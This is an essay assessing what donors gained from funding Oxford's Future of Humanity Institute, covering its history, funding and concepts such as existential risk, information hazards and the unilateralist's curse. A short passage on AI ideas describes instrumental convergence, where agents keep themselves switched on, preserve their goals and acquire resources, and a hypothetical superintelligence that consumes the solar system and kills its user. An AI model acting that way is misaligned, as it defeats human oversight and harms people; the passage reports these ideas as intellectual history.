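# What donors got for funding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

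## The institute and how to judge what its funding bought

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the threats to them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, whose first grant covered three years. Oxford closed the institute almost nineteen years after its founding, on 16 April 2024, after a long conflict between FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it.

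FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and grew to about 40 staff shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. They came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and several other fields, and they did not have to teach. In the early years they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve human abilities. From about 2010 they worked mainly on artificial intelligence, but also studied engineered pandemics, the copying of human brains into computers, and why nobody has found any trace of alien civilisations.

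FHI had its own name and donors, but it was part of the Faculty, which employed its staff and paid them on Oxford's pay scale. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that academics from outside FHI sat on the panels that chose its researchers, and that grants went into an account within the Faculty. Donors therefore depended on Bostrom's team to do the research and on the Faculty's administrators to approve the hiring and release the money.

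Existential risk is one of three terms that come up constantly in FHI's work. Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently destroy most of what it could have become. Extinction is only one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity stagnates forever, reaches its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches them and then ruins itself. On this definition, a nuclear war that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but a stable world regime that blocked all further progress could be one even if it killed nobody. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a reason for the word "prematurely" by pointing out that humanity will die out whatever anyone does, because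 the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so the loss lies in dying out early.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open how it would be built. Macrostrategy, a name FHI adopted only in its later years, is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Much of this work was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would overturn a whole plan, as when a traveller discovers that the map has been upside down.

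### Hits-based giving

FHI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In April 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published an essay on what he called hits-based giving. He was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure, provided that the rare successes were large enough to make up for the failures. As an illustration, he compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them.

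Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is often well suited to long shots, because private donors need neither profits nor votes and so can back ideas that are unproven or will take decades to matter. His precedents were the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in farming; Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill; and the donors who built up the conservative legal movement in the United States. He acknowledged that the list might suffer from survivorship bias, because failed bets have left fewer traces. He also noted that he had chosen the cases for the size of their effects, not for whether those effects were good; a liberal reader, for example, may think that the legal movement's donors succeeded enormously and that the country is worse off for it.

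The approach omits several ordinary safeguards. Karnofsky did not want to require strong evidence in advance, defer to expert opinion, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He and many of his staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, had helped found it. Because funder and grantee belonged to the same social circle, the funder's enthusiasm for FHI is weaker evidence of its quality than a stranger's would be.

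Karnofsky proposed different safeguards to replace the usual ones. A funder should consider the worst plausible result of a project as well as the best. It should also know the other funders in the field, since it may otherwise pay for something that another donor would have funded a little later or had turned down for good reason. His ideal grant had few or no conditions and went to a person with an unusual outlook that hardly anyone else appreciated. Bostrom fits that description very well. Open Philanthropy (2017) still described hits-based giving as a consistent theme of its work in the year it made that first major grant.

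This standard is hard to apply to a single grantee. If nine bets in ten are expected to fail, a failure proves nothing against the person who made the bet, and the doctrine can excuse almost any result. The proper test would be the record of a whole portfolio. Eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Peter Wildeford (2016) called for a study of that kind in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. For one institute, we can still judge whether the bet was reasonable given what the funder knew at the time and, separately, whether it succeeded.

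The reinsurance company Amlin's funding was closer to a purchase than to this kind of bet. Amlin paid FHI to study the risks that arise when a whole industry relies on the same catastrophe models. In 2015 it got a scoring system for those risks, and it could check that this was what it had paid for.

### Why an institute of ideas is hard to score

FHI's results are harder to measure than those of a charity that hands out mosquito nets, which can count the nets and rely on trials to estimate how many deaths they prevent. FHI produced ideas and trained people. An idea has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and that person has usually met other versions of it elsewhere. A researcher's most important work may come ten years later, under another employer. Even work done at FHI could take years to finish. Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general in 2009, and its chapter on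 AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, which was still an unfinished manuscript in 2012 and came out in 2014.

Publications are the obvious thing to count. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), that the Faculty's currency was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Such ideas have no standard measure. Bostrom kept a running score for FHI on an office whiteboard, which rose slowly over the years and dropped after setbacks, but he told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery". Even counting papers takes care, because the list of key papers on FHI's closing page has one 2012 article under both AI safety and human enhancement.

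### Four questions to ask of a grant

The first question is which concepts, books, programmes and careers FHI's staff produced with the money. The answer is mostly documented.

The next consideration is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the thing being judged. If FHI had never existed, some of its researchers would have written similar papers in other departments, and other people would have had some of the same ideas. Sandberg concedes that FHI was not the only early actor on many topics, and that associates outside it often did most of the work of building the field. A grant can also have counterfactual impact by making an idea arrive sooner. If the idea arrives five years sooner, the impact is five years' use of it, which may be worth a great deal or very little depending on what happens in those years.

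Judging FHI also means asking whether its effect was good or bad on balance, as well as how large it was. For most research institutes the worst likely outcome is waste, but FHI worked on dangerous technologies, and warning about a technology can also attract people to it. Bostrom's argument for work on existential risk shows how much depends on this. He took 10<sup>16</sup> as a conservative figure for the human lives that could still be lived on Earth. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, then has an expected value of 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. On those terms practically any grant that helped at all was worth the money. But a book that raised the risk by the same amount would have caused an expected loss of a hundred million lives, so the huge stakes make it more important to know whether the work helped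 or harmed, without showing which it did.

The last thing to consider is what went into FHI. Donors' money is the largest visible part, and the relevant amount is what FHI spent, because it never spent a large part of its biggest grant. Staff also gave up income, since some could have earned far more elsewhere. One administrator, for example, had a law degree from Yale and started as a volunteer doing office chores. The hours spent on disputes with the Faculty count too.

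The return on a grant combines all four answers. It is the good the grant did, minus any harm, compared with what would have happened without it, and relative to its cost.

### Average and marginal return

A donor can ask whether all the money given to FHI was well spent, or whether the last grant was. The answers may differ, as an invented case shows. Suppose an institute receives £1 million and produces work that its donors value at £10 million, of which £6 million worth would have appeared elsewhere. The grant has added £4 million worth of work that nobody else would have done. The donors then give another £1 million. By now the institute has already hired the best people, its offices are full and new appointments take a year to approve, so the second grant adds only £500,000 worth of such work.

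| | Cost | Counterfactual gain | Gain per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | £1.0m | £4.0m | £4.00 |
| Second grant | £1.0m | £0.5m | £0.50 |
| Both together | £2.0m | £4.5m | £2.25 |

The average return is £2.25 per pound, but the marginal return, the return on the last money added, is 50 pence per pound, so the second grant lost half its value. A donor who looked only at the average would give a third million. The marginal return can also exceed the average, if a small first grant achieves little until a second one brings the team up to a workable size.

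The distinction matters for FHI because its income was modest for its first decade and rose steeply after the success of *Superintelligence*. FHI therefore produced its most famous work before it had much money. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of funding. Most grantees would say they value freedom from restrictions, but fewer would volunteer that the amount matters less.

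### The people who wrote the history

Sandberg's final report is the fullest source on FHI, but he is an insider who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He warns in the preamble that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and describes it as his own perspective with input from colleagues. The institute published the report itself (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). Oxford's research archive, which files it as an oral history, received it four days before the closure.

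Sandberg's bias is clear in places, as when he lists existential risk and astronomical waste among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". Bostrom published the papers on those two ideas in 2002 and 2003, and FHI's own closing page marks both as "pre-FHI", so donors to FHI cannot have funded them. Sandberg is more dependable on sums of money, which he totals by funder and period, and on failures, which he had reason to leave out. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and that it "somewhat failed" to reorganise itself as it grew.

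Ough's article is the main account by a journalist. He spoke to many former staff and obtained a critical resignation letter that one of them had written to Bostrom. He could not get the university's side, because the chair of the Faculty declined an interview and the university answered his detailed questions with a short general statement. He is also fairly close to his subject. He expanded the article into *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website with Ough's permission, and the book's publisher advertises Ough as embedded in the field of existential risk. Ough and Sandberg disagree about who froze FHI's hiring in 2020, which matters for assigning blame. Ough writes that the university did, and Sandberg that the Faculty did.

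Oxford's public comments are only a few sentences long. The forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces the university's statement to a philosophy blog. In it, the university called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the researchers for an important contribution, and gave no reason. Nearly everything known about the Faculty's conduct therefore comes from people who felt wronged by it. They may well be right, but their accounts don't independently confirm one another.

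## 2005 to 2010: the first grant and the start of existential-risk research

Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin planned to fund research on the future there. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Oxford then seated him next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors, though Ough warns that the details are hazy after twenty years. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history.

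The gift founded the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research on global problems across the university. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), an American forecasting group, described the design as a hub with changeable spokes, in which a small central staff supports research institutes on an endowment of £3 million a year. FHI was one of these institutes. By Sandberg's figures, the School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, through a multi-year grant and later extensions. That is roughly £200,000 a year, and less than 2% of what Martin gave Oxford. The first instalment was enough to support FHI's first three researchers.

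The School's project page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, gives 2012 as the end of the School's support, but a 2018 news item from the School, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, gives 2015. The later date probably includes a second grant of £1.2 million, for a sister programme on future technology that Bostrom also directed.

In its ten-year report, *Ideas into Action*, the School lists among its conditions for support that the work "could not have been undertaken" otherwise. For FHI this is mostly plausible, though every funder would like to believe it of its grants. Bostrom had already published on existential risk without an institute and would presumably have gone on writing, but funding for a team would have been harder to find. Academic funders, as Sandberg remarks, prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and in 2005 FHI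 had none of these. Martin, who thought of the 21st century as a "make or break century", also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and came to its conference in 2008.

### Enhancement and brain emulation

The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page listed four research programmes. One was on global catastrophic risks and two were on improving human beings. The fourth was on the impact of future technologies, and its description mentioned artificial intelligence only as an example, alongside molecular manufacturing.

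FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Oxford's share of the work was on cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve memory, attention or reasoning in healthy people. FHI did this work with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was in the same office building.

Some of the enhancement papers from these years offered tools that readers could apply elsewhere. In Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test (2006), people who think it would be bad to raise a human trait, such as intelligence, should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they need to give a reason. Without one, they may simply be attached to the status quo. Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary heuristic (2009) starts with a challenge to supporters of enhancement: if a change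 to the body would be so useful, why has evolution not made it already? Sometimes there is a good answer, such as that food is no longer scarce, which makes the change more promising.

In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail for the software to function as the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which describes what such a copy would require. The field has stayed small. Many of the original participants returned to Oxford for a second workshop in 2023. Sandberg, one of the field's main enthusiasts, reports that much of what was speculative in 2007 had become practical by 2023.

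### The 2008 conference and the first papers on risk

FHI held its Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. It defined global catastrophic risks as those that seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale, a wider class than existential risks. Oxford University Press published a book of essays with the same title that year. Bostrom edited it with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, and it covered subjects including asteroids, nuclear war, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse.

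The conference mattered mainly because it brought together people who had been working on these dangers separately, each within a specialism. The participants included Joseph Cirincione, president of a foundation working against nuclear proliferation; two founders of a centre on the dangers of nanotechnology; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on AI who was then little known in universities. The day after the conference closed, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell led a workshop on what governments could do, and he published its proceedings as *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008).

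FHI's early papers on risk were mostly about method. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Sandberg and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand asked how far anyone should trust a calculation that some disaster is extremely unlikely. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is correct. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the risk is one in a thousand when it does. The risk from a mistaken argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, so the real risk depends almost entirely on how often experts get such arguments wrong. The three applied this to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet and found the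 existing safety analysis somewhat flawed.

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, explains why estimates based on the Earth's past put the rate of the worst disasters too low. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing, so the past looks safer than it was. The editors of the journal *Risk Analysis* chose the paper as their best of the year.

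A third paper, by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, appeared in *Nature* in 2005 and set an upper limit on the rate of planet-destroying events. FHI counts it among its achievements, but the institute was only months old when the paper was published, so Martin's money can have paid for very little of the work.

Outsiders noticed this work. For a national assessment of university research, the University of Oxford submitted a case study of Bostrom's influence, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. According to the case study, he advised the consultancy Booz Allen in 2009, and the US State Department's Global Futures Forum and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems in 2010. Oxford wrote the document to win credit, and most of it lists people who asked for advice, with little on what they did with it. One exception is the insurer Amlin, which Bostrom advised in 2010. Amlin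 liked the advice enough to put £900,000 into joint research with FHI, more than two-thirds of what Martin's School had given in its first round.

### Overcoming Bias

In November 2006 FHI started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future. Its best-known contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. The blog eventually became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong, a discussion forum, grew out of *Overcoming Bias* in 2009. It had more than a million visitors by the end of 2010 and became a main meeting place for people worried about AI.

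FHI's share of the credit is small. Kaj Sotala (2011), a LessWrong writer, noted in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* that both FHI and the Singularity Institute, the Californian group where Yudkowsky worked, claimed the forum as an achievement. Sotala credited it to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created it. A commenter listed FHI's contribution as an endorsement, a link and the writing of Hanson, who was paid by George Mason University in Virginia. The blog may have had more influence than anything else FHI started in these years, and it cost the donors almost nothing.

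### What restricted money did to the research

The institute was productive. From November 2005 to July 2007 it counted 40 journal papers, 32 more in preparation, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. The 40 journal papers work out to nearly six per person per year for a director and three researchers, although the total may include work by unpaid associates.

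Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this output may have done more to satisfy the grants' requirements than to serve the institute's purposes. Staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Hiring also suffered, because the outside philosophers on appointment panels wanted candidates whose work they could assess. FHI chose one researcher, a philosopher of mind, from more than 170 applicants. His papers included one on John Locke and whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise a cube by looking at it. He later left for an ordinary philosophy job.

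Bostrom explained the problem to potential donors in a LessWrong comment that Sandberg reprints in a footnote. Without enough private money, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and those required work on less important problems. He added that it would be unfortunate if private funders then held the less relevant work against FHI. A donor who cared about existential risk would see many publications about enhancement and give elsewhere, which left FHI more dependent on the funders who had asked for that work.

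Some of the enhancement research that later looked like a distraction forced on FHI by funders had been the institute's own choice. Two of its four founding programmes were about enhancement before the EU project began. Bostrom and Sandberg, who had belonged to the same online group of transhumanists since the 1990s, wanted to study the subject. By about 2010 they had come to think that it would matter less than catastrophic risk or AI. Funders' restrictions continued after the subject changed. When Beckstead (2014), then an FHI researcher, interviewed the institute's manager for *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, only Bostrom and one colleague could work almost entirely on what they thought most important.

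### What a donor could have seen in 2010

Sotala made his comparison to decide where to donate, so it shows what an interested donor could find out at the time. In its report for 2008 to 2010, FHI highlighted 22 journal articles and also listed 34 book chapters, 95 talks and about 100 media appearances. For half of that period, FHI had only two working researchers, Bostrom and Sandberg. The Singularity Institute had 15 papers, with one citation in total. Sotala found FHI's record much more impressive overall, but less focused on AI.

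FHI and the Singularity Institute had similar budgets. A commenter calculated from FHI's annual report that it had about £462,000 (around $711,000) for the year from October 2008, while the Singularity Institute had revenue of $628,000 in 2009. Half of FHI's money came from the Martin School and half from private donors, one of whom gave £161,308. The researcher Carl Shulman estimated that a two-year post at FHI cost about $200,000, and guessed that one in every two or three hires would be as good as Sandberg or Ord. On those figures, donors paid $400,000 to $600,000 for each excellent researcher, and the better ones tended to stay.

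More money might not have produced more research straight away. The same commenter calculated that FHI had spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for 2006–07. But he suspected he was misreading the tables, and others pointed out that FHI said it would hire more people if it could afford them.

Citation counts would have misled a donor about which work to value. When it closed, FHI published a list of key books and papers, which the table shows beside Sotala's counts.

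| Work | Citations by September 2011 | On FHI's closing list |
|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive Enhancement* (article, 2009) | 39 | No |
| *Human Enhancement* (book, 2009) | 22 | Yes |
| *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) | 15 | Yes |
| *Probing the Improbable* (2010) | 5 | Yes |

The enhancement article is the most cited of these items and the only one that FHI left out of its closing list. Sotala doubted that the citation counts meant much, since the newest papers had had little time to gather citations, while the enhancement article had been online in draft since 2006. The closing list is also biased, because FHI drew it up long after it had turned to AI. But the change of view had already happened by April 2014, before *Superintelligence* was published and brought fame. Ó hÉigeartaigh then named the 2008 conference and book, the roadmap, *Probing the Improbable* and the *Nature* paper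 as the standout achievements of the early years. He put enhancement at the end, in a general list of other work.

Some sympathisers had seen the value of the risk research much earlier. In October 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), a group that campaigns against catastrophic technological risks, gave Martin its annual award and cited FHI's work on those risks. In 2010 a donor who shared that interest could have made a decent case for FHI as a productive and fairly cheap research group, based on the conference, the book and two good papers on method, though nothing in that record suggested that a bestseller about AI would follow.

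Martin's School's most important decision was probably to extend its funding. The first three years paid for the roadmap, the conference and a lot of work on enhancement ethics, which many other philosophers were also writing about. Without the extension, FHI would have had to find other money or close before it finished *Probing the Improbable* and *Anthropic Shadow*, and before Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence*.

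## Whether the existential-risk concepts would have appeared anyway

Admirers credit FHI with other ideas besides those in *Probing the Improbable* and *Anthropic Shadow*. The central one is existential risk, and Sandberg is fairly careful about it in the body of his report. He writes that other people had considered human extinction before, but that FHI pioneered its systematic study and built a field around it. The dates of the original papers help to show how much of this donors can take credit for.

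### Existential risk and astronomical waste

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian group that promotes nanotechnology. He then invited comments on a longer version, a paper about what he called existential risks, through a short Foresight Institute notice titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. A journal published the paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale, three years before FHI opened.

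*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from a car theft, a country from a recession, and humanity from a thinning of the ozone layer. Fatal car crashes and genocide are also limited in scope, but their victims cannot recover. Existential risks are the dangers that affect all of humanity and from which it cannot recover.

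Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He reasons from the case of a single person, for whom permanent brain damage or a life sentence, like death, can destroy the chance of living the life that person hoped for. The loss is the difference between what happens and what could have happened. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be a horror but not an existential disaster, since humanity could recover from it.

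This first version is more openly transhumanist than the later one. Bostrom called his four classes bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", so a peaceful and contented world stuck at the human stage would count as a disaster.

People cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because they could not recover from the first error. Bostrom therefore proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He also proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought superintelligence was worth having early, despite its own dangers, because it could help with the other risks. He complained that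 scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, and he considered it a mistake to put the total risk below 25%.

By 2002, the idea that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involved was already twenty years old. The American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a nuclear war could prevent all future generations from existing as well as kill the living one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone ends a history that might have continued for a very long time. John Leslie, a philosopher in Canada, surveyed the possible causes of extinction in *The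 End of the World* (1996), and Bostrom thanks him for comments on the 2002 paper.

Two more books came out before FHI existed. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003), and the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, accelerators and other dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). Bostrom added a named category that included both extinction and permanent stagnation, and a rule for action.

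Bostrom's other major concept from before FHI was astronomical waste. In a 2003 paper of that name, he estimated that at least 100 trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the surrounding galaxies. He argued that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of expanding quickly. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste only a small fraction of what they could support, and it would be worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding at all, as when an asteroid kills everyone, rather than the loss from delay.

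### Ideas about AI that others reached too

Two ideas that Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence* originated largely in California. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. For example, an agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make money will both do better if they stay switched on, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources.

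The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this second idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since about 2001 that an AI would not acquire human values unless its makers put them there, and he made the case to academic readers in a chapter of FHI's 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom gave both ideas their present names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

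Bostrom had himself used an example in 2002 that contains both ideas. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine is brilliant but its goal is trivial, and it takes the matter only as a means to that goal. Three people, two of them outside Oxford, were so close to the same ideas by 2008 that FHI's absence would probably have delayed them by a few years at most. FHI's contribution was a short, orderly statement of the ideas that philosophers could argue with.

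### Information hazards

FHI has a stronger claim to the concepts that first appeared in its own papers. One is the information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Bostrom (2009) gave FHI as his address in a draft of *Information Hazards*, and the final version came out two years later.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several ways that information can cause harm. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, since an attacker could use it directly. An idea hazard can cause harm without such details. For example, a capable physicist who learns that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because an attacker must search countless possible methods for a good one, and an expert who singles out the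 most dangerous method saves him the search. The problem is worst for people who study defence, because the more accurately they identify a country's greatest weakness, the more they help its enemies.

Secrecy has its own dangers, because clumsy censorship draws attention to what it is meant to hide. Margaret Thatcher's government made *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, a bestseller by trying to ban it. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. A scientist with a dangerous result can use his paper to identify what might go wrong, but not to determine whether she should publish.

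People had acted on the idea of an information hazard long before Bostrom named it. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that might help people make weapons. Without Bostrom's paper, biologists would still have had rules about dangerous research, but they would have lacked a general term that also covered ideas, attention and military strategy.

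### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas (2013) set out the unilateralist's curse in an FHI working paper. The curse concerns decisions that any one member of a group can take for everybody. Suppose that several laboratories have each made the same discovery, that any one of them can make it public by publishing, and that all of them care only about the common good. Publishing would do harm, but each laboratory estimates its value with some error and publishes if the estimate is positive.

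Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a simple model of this. Let the true value of publishing be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes wrong when its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 0.16. If N laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

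P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

| Laboratories able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The group in this example goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Nobody is selfish, reckless or even biased, since the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If the five laboratories took a majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication would fall from 58% to about 3%. Even letting the tallest scientist decide, which is one of the paper's own suggestions, would lower the chance to 16%.

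When the laboratories cannot talk to one another, each can still require a higher estimate before it acts, and how much higher depends on how many others could act. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block a plan, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

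"The Unilateralist's Curse" took its structure from auction theory. In an auction the highest bidder has probably overestimated the value of the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. The new idea was that people who want only to do good can make the same kind of mistake. One of the paper's historical cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell no one, although other scientists could have revealed the same thing. When war broke out he told his colleagues and so set off Britain's bomb project, but he later thought he had overestimated the danger from Germany.

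The Oxford Martin School and the Wellcome Trust funded this paper. Its concept is probably the best example of one that FHI's donors can take credit for. Economics had a closely related idea, but the concept had no well-known rival, and it came from a team. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired to work on AI safety, was already writing about a version of the problem in 2012.

### From anthropic shadow to the vulnerable world

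The origin of anthropic shadow is less clear. Suppose a supervolcano had a 50% chance of erupting during some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 45 have one that kills everyone, and five have one with survivors. Only five of the 55 inhabited worlds, about 9%, have an eruption in their history. People who judged the danger from their own past would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero.

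Milan Ćirković had already published this model, with the same numbers, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He was the sole author and was based at the observatory in Belgrade. When Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the model up in 2010, they named it, extended it to a series of disasters and worked out which hazards it affects. FHI had also helped with the 2007 paper, in which Ćirković thanks it for its hospitality while he was conceiving the work, and thanks Bostrom and Sandberg for discussions. That help cost FHI's donors very little, and Serbia's science ministry paid for part of his work.

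In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Toby Ord of FHI, with the Oxford biologist Michael Bonsall, put an upper limit on the rate of natural extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year it would be about one in ten. The true risk is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. Sandberg considers this a strong case that the risks people create are larger than the natural ones. Bostrom had made the same argument informally in 2002, but he warned that survivors would see a reassuring past however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall mainly added the calculation and a check for that bias.

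The other two concepts are about how to think of the whole future. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a gap in Bostrom's definition. A totalitarian regime might take over the world and leave only a slight chance of escape. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent. If it is one and people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. If a free future is worth 100 and the regime leaves a 5% chance of regaining it, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 5 and counts as a catastrophe whatever happens next.

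An escape would raise the value to 100 again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe existential hope. Greaves discusses the idea in her survey of definitions and considers how useful it would be in practice.

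Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people willing to use such bombs would have been enough to cause devastation. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become much better at preventing crimes or at solving global problems together, or people's motives become less varied. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the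 hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The case that ideas arrive anyway

In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will take the next step. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that simultaneous discovery is the normal case and that many discoveries appear to have had only one author because the others gave up when they saw the result in print. Merton still left a place for genius, citing the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. It took many other scientists to make the discoveries that Kelvin made by himself.

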